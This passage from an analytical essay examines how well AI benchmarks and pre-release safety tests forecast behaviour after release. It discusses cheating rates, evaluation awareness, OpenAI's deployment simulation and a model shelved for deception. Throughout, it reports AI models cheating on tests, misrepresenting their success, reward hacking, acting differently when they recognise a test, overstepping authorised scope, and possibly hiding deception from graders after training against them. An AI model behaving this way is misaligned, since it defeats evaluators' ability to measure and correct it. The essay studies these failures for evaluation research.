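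Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But a model's developer doesn't reliably predict its cheating rate, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

Suppose two models each pass 80% of the tasks on another benchmark, and one cheats in 0.8% of its runs while the other cheats in 62.8%, the lowest and highest rates in Gray Swan's test. If the grader counts successful cheating as a pass, the first model must have solved at least 79.2% of the tasks honestly. The second did not cheat in 37.2% of its runs, so it solved at most 37.2% of the tasks honestly, and only 17.2% if every run with cheating passed. The 80% score is therefore a good measure of ability only for the first model.

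Cheating rates from one test may not carry over to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated. A customer who runs many agents together could therefore see far more cheating than a test of single agents would predict.

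The rate may be much lower in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Zhang measured something narrower than Gray Swan did, in a different mix of models, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

The average can also hide which scenarios the cheating happens in. A rate of 8% could mean that a model always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest, or that it cheats occasionally in all of them. A customer whose work resembles neither of those two scenarios may see little cheating in the first case, but every customer should expect some in the second.

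Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. Developers still have a reason to lower a published cheating rate, and could do so by making models more honest or by making the cheating harder to detect. The rate could also fall if models recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and cheat less only during tests. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating may become a larger problem for evaluators if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

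The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is plausible, but it is another forecast from an early proxy. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same models into high-stakes work and check whether those with high cheating rates caused more trouble there.

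### Ranking benchmarks by predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later result that matters. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, want evaluators to judge AI agents by whether their ranking on a benchmark holds up on tasks outside it. They propose three tests, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Rank the agents on some of a benchmark's tasks and check the ranking on the others.
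2. Rank them on some kinds of task, such as maintaining chillers, and check the ranking on another kind, such as maintaining hydraulic pumps.
3. Reword the tasks, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details, and check whether the ranking stays the same.

Passing the first test shows little because the two sets of tasks are so alike, but failing it would be a serious problem for a benchmark.

In one competition, 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. On planning tasks, the public leaderboard ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking on hidden tasks, and scores averaged 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. On tasks that agents had to carry out, the correlation was −0.13, but this was based on only 13 teams, and the data are compatible with anything from −0.64 to 0.45. If these were mostly teams with high public scores, the narrower range of scores would also have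 weakened the correlation.

Patel and colleagues suggest a formula that would lower an agent's benchmark score if its rank varied between the three tests or its results varied between tasks:

adjusted score = α × average score − β × variation in rank − γ × variation between tasks

They have not yet chosen the weights α, β and γ or tested the formula, but they have said in advance what would count against their position. One such result is a correlation of 0.85 or more between the original and new rankings in at least two of the three tests, which would mean that ordinary leaderboards already forecast well enough.

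*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used part of each of eight benchmarks to predict agents' results on the whole benchmark. It tested the predictions on agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. With the best choice of tasks, the predictions put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less accurate, explaining 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when the scaffolds were familiar. A customer can therefore trust a shortened benchmark more for choosing between two agents than for estimating how often either will succeed.

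This test is easier than any of Patel and colleagues' three, because the tasks used for the forecast also count toward the final score. An agent that had memorised all the benchmark's answers would rank highly in both the forecast and the final score.

All of these comparisons are between one set of test tasks and another. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluators should instead measure how much an AI system changes what its users can achieve, including after they stop using it. They describe 28 cases in which systems with good test results disappointed in practice, including a hospital detection system that missed 67% of sepsis cases. They chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples cannot be used to estimate how often benchmarks fail. Their own method is still a proposal, which they illustrate with an invented example.

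METR's patch review comes closer to measuring predictive validity because it compares benchmark results with the judgement of people who maintain real software. But it covered only five models, too few to show how well the benchmark ranks models. A stronger test would record the benchmark scores of several dozen models at release, give each model to randomly chosen teams, and compare how much work the teams completed over the following months. Many of the models would be out of date by the end, but the results would still show which benchmarks had forecast useful work.

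## Forecasts of AI behaviour checked after release

Developers also test whether a new model will misbehave. They might give it a task that it can't finish without breaking a rule and count how often it breaks the rule. That count is an early proxy. The final outcome is how often the model misbehaves once the public is using it, which nobody can measure before release.

Safety tests can be poor forecasts of how a model will behave after release. Test designers choose unusually difficult situations and check only for problems they have thought of. The model can also distort the result if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

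### Evaluation awareness

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore miss dangerous abilities. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Evaluation awareness can increase without developers intending it. OpenAI found that reasoning about being tested increased while it was training o3 and later models to be more capable.

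One sentence in the prompt can change a test result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task designed to tempt models to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

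Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. This effect may also explain the Fable 5.2 result, since the added sentence mentioned what the benchmark measured.

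Forecasters can't apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness because even the direction of the error varies. Counting how often a model mentions being tested does not solve the problem, since one model may mention tests less than another but recognise them just as often. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo cautioned that the lower figure is not clearly an improvement.

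### How deployment simulation works

One way to make a test look like real use is to build it from real conversations. OpenAI published a method for this in June 2026, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to that message and delete the rest.
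2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have another model count how many replies contain it. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. If the new model is released, apply the same grading to real conversations with it and compare the two rates.

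For example, the graders found hateful content in about 25 of every 100,000 simulated replies by GPT-5.4. After release, they found it in 39 of every 100,000 real ones.

The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 served only as the starting point, so there were three releases to forecast. The 20 categories of misbehaviour ranged from harassment to lying about the results of a web search. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

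When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled simulated ones as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%), but it gave that label to at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests. This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which it may not do unprompted. In tests of whether a model would secretly work against its developers or users, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 26.8% of samples. Nearly all of these came from one test, where the rate was 44%, and in several others it was zero.

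### What OpenAI fixed in advance

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective because the researchers ran the simulations after the models' release. They fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes, and those forecasts went through three versions.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first used the previous model's rate of each misbehaviour as the forecast. The second used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's name for real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already uses these in launch decisions, but they cover only nine of the 20 categories. The table gives p-values, the probability that, if the simulation were no better, it would show an advantage at least as large as the one observed.

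| GPT-5.4 forecasts | What the researchers knew | p-value against "no change" | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026 | The model was not yet out | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April 2026 | The model was out, but they had not looked at the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final | They had seen the outcomes and corrected two errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April forecasts came from a more realistic version of the simulation, but the categories, scoring rule and statistical tests stayed the same. Both later corrections made the simulation look worse. One fixed the estimates based on difficult prompts, and the other fixed a copying error that had listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268.

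Williams and colleagues made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation that the simulation beats difficult prompts. A developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 in March would have had only the first set of forecasts, in which neither advantage was statistically significant.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was best at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the frequency of a misbehaviour covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for difficult prompts.

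The comparison between the simulation and difficult prompts is less decisive than it looks, partly because nine of the 13 cases were retrospective. Three of the six misses for difficult prompts were ties, in which neither the old nor the new model gave any unsafe replies about extremism, so the method predicted no change. Counting these ties as misses is reasonable, because a test that never detects extremism is a poor way to forecast it. Without them, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and difficult prompts in 7 of 10. For GPT-5.4 alone, with small changes included, each method predicted the direction of change correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

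Forecasting the exact rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was on average no better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66), though it scored better in 11 of the 20 categories.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this to decide when to trust the simulation, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. Counting only the categories with large changes also favours the simulation, since the no-change forecast is then always wrong by a factor of at least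 1.5.

The average also depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours, because the scoring rule gives them more weight. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

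The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, while the no-change forecast would have missed a threefold rise. Large errors in the forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking cancelled out this advantage.

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation underestimated it 21-fold. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. This kept the model and the conversations the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation's setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. Without the errors it caused, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

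The researchers suspect that the main fault, since fixed, was generating replies through different software from ChatGPT's. Unrealistic tools may also have contributed. Either way, comparability failed because the same model behaved differently in the simulation and in use.

A more basic limit is that the method can miss rare misbehaviour. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this was shown only in retrospect and for one fairly common problem. A disastrous failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

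### Simulating an agent's tools

The method is harder to apply to agents, which may edit files or contact other computers hundreds of times during a task. Letting an untested model use the real tools could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

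They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. A GPT-5.4 model was given a real and a simulated version of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This realism score is a proxy, and the researchers had optimised for it. Over eight rounds, they alternately improved the simulator and the model that judged it. The result shows that this judge could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones, but not that the forecasts of misbehaviour are accurate. The similarity between GPT-5.4's simulated and real misbehaviour rates is better evidence of accuracy. The study also forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour this way but did not compare those forecasts with its behaviour in later use. OpenAI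 has continued to use the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts from simulated Codex sessions.

### A version for outside evaluators

Only developers have recent private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat these forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free use of older OpenAI models.

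Forecasts from about 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. About 64% of the time, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The forecasts are useful for rough estimates but weak for choosing between similar models.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because it is hard to tell that a model is hiding doubts if you can't see them. The method was also much less accurate for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which rarely come up in these short, old conversations.

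An outside evaluator could still use WildChat to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 of its prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

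However, this is agreement between two proxies. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly reflect everyday faults such as made-up facts, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. They also worried that the judge, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI. Only real usage data from the other companies could show whether the forecasts work for their models.

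### If developers trained against the graders

A developer could also use the simulation's graders in training, penalising every reply they flag. Williams and colleagues did not test this, so its effects can only be inferred. If the graders were accurate, real misbehaviour should fall. But training against a grader can also teach a model to misbehave in ways the grader misses.

The check after release might not reveal that the graders have started to miss more misbehaviour, because it uses the same graders as the forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 replies and the graders catch 80 of them, both in the simulation and after release. The developer then trains the next model against the graders. That model misbehaves in 70 of every 100,000 replies, but the graders catch only 10, both in the simulation and after release. The forecast matches the measured rate, so it looks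 perfect. The developer would believe that misbehaviour had fallen by almost 90%, when it had fallen by 30%.

The risk is probably greatest for deception, because the graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect it. Training could remove the reasoning that reveals the deception without removing the deception itself. A developer could guard against this by having people review a random sample of real conversations, or by keeping a separate grader that it never uses in training. Public datasets of conversations, such as WildChat, carry a similar risk, since any developer can train on them before an outsider runs the test.

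### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Nobody can carry out the fifth step if the developer doesn't release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

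OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, describes these as tests of whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions. The decision not to release it may well have protected users, but it also means that nobody will find out how often the model would have overstepped or misreported its work in public use. The six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied all behaved better in use than in safety tests, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have done so too, or it might have behaved as badly as the tests suggested.

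A developer observes outcomes only for the models it releases, and this selective observation can bias its record of its own forecasts. Suppose two models would each misbehave in 20 of every 100,000 replies, but the developer forecasts 10 for the first and 40 for the second. If it releases only models with forecasts below 25, it will release the first and find that it misbehaves twice as often as expected. It will never learn that its forecast for the second was double the true rate. If it then doubles all its forecasts to correct for the error it saw, it will block even more models that are no worse than the one it released.

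The behaviour of later models in use can't show whether the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra were right. This includes GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers that model's safety tests. A developer could learn something by letting its own staff use a blocked model under close monitoring, if that is safe enough. But staff mostly use a model for different work than the public does, so this would check only part of the forecast.
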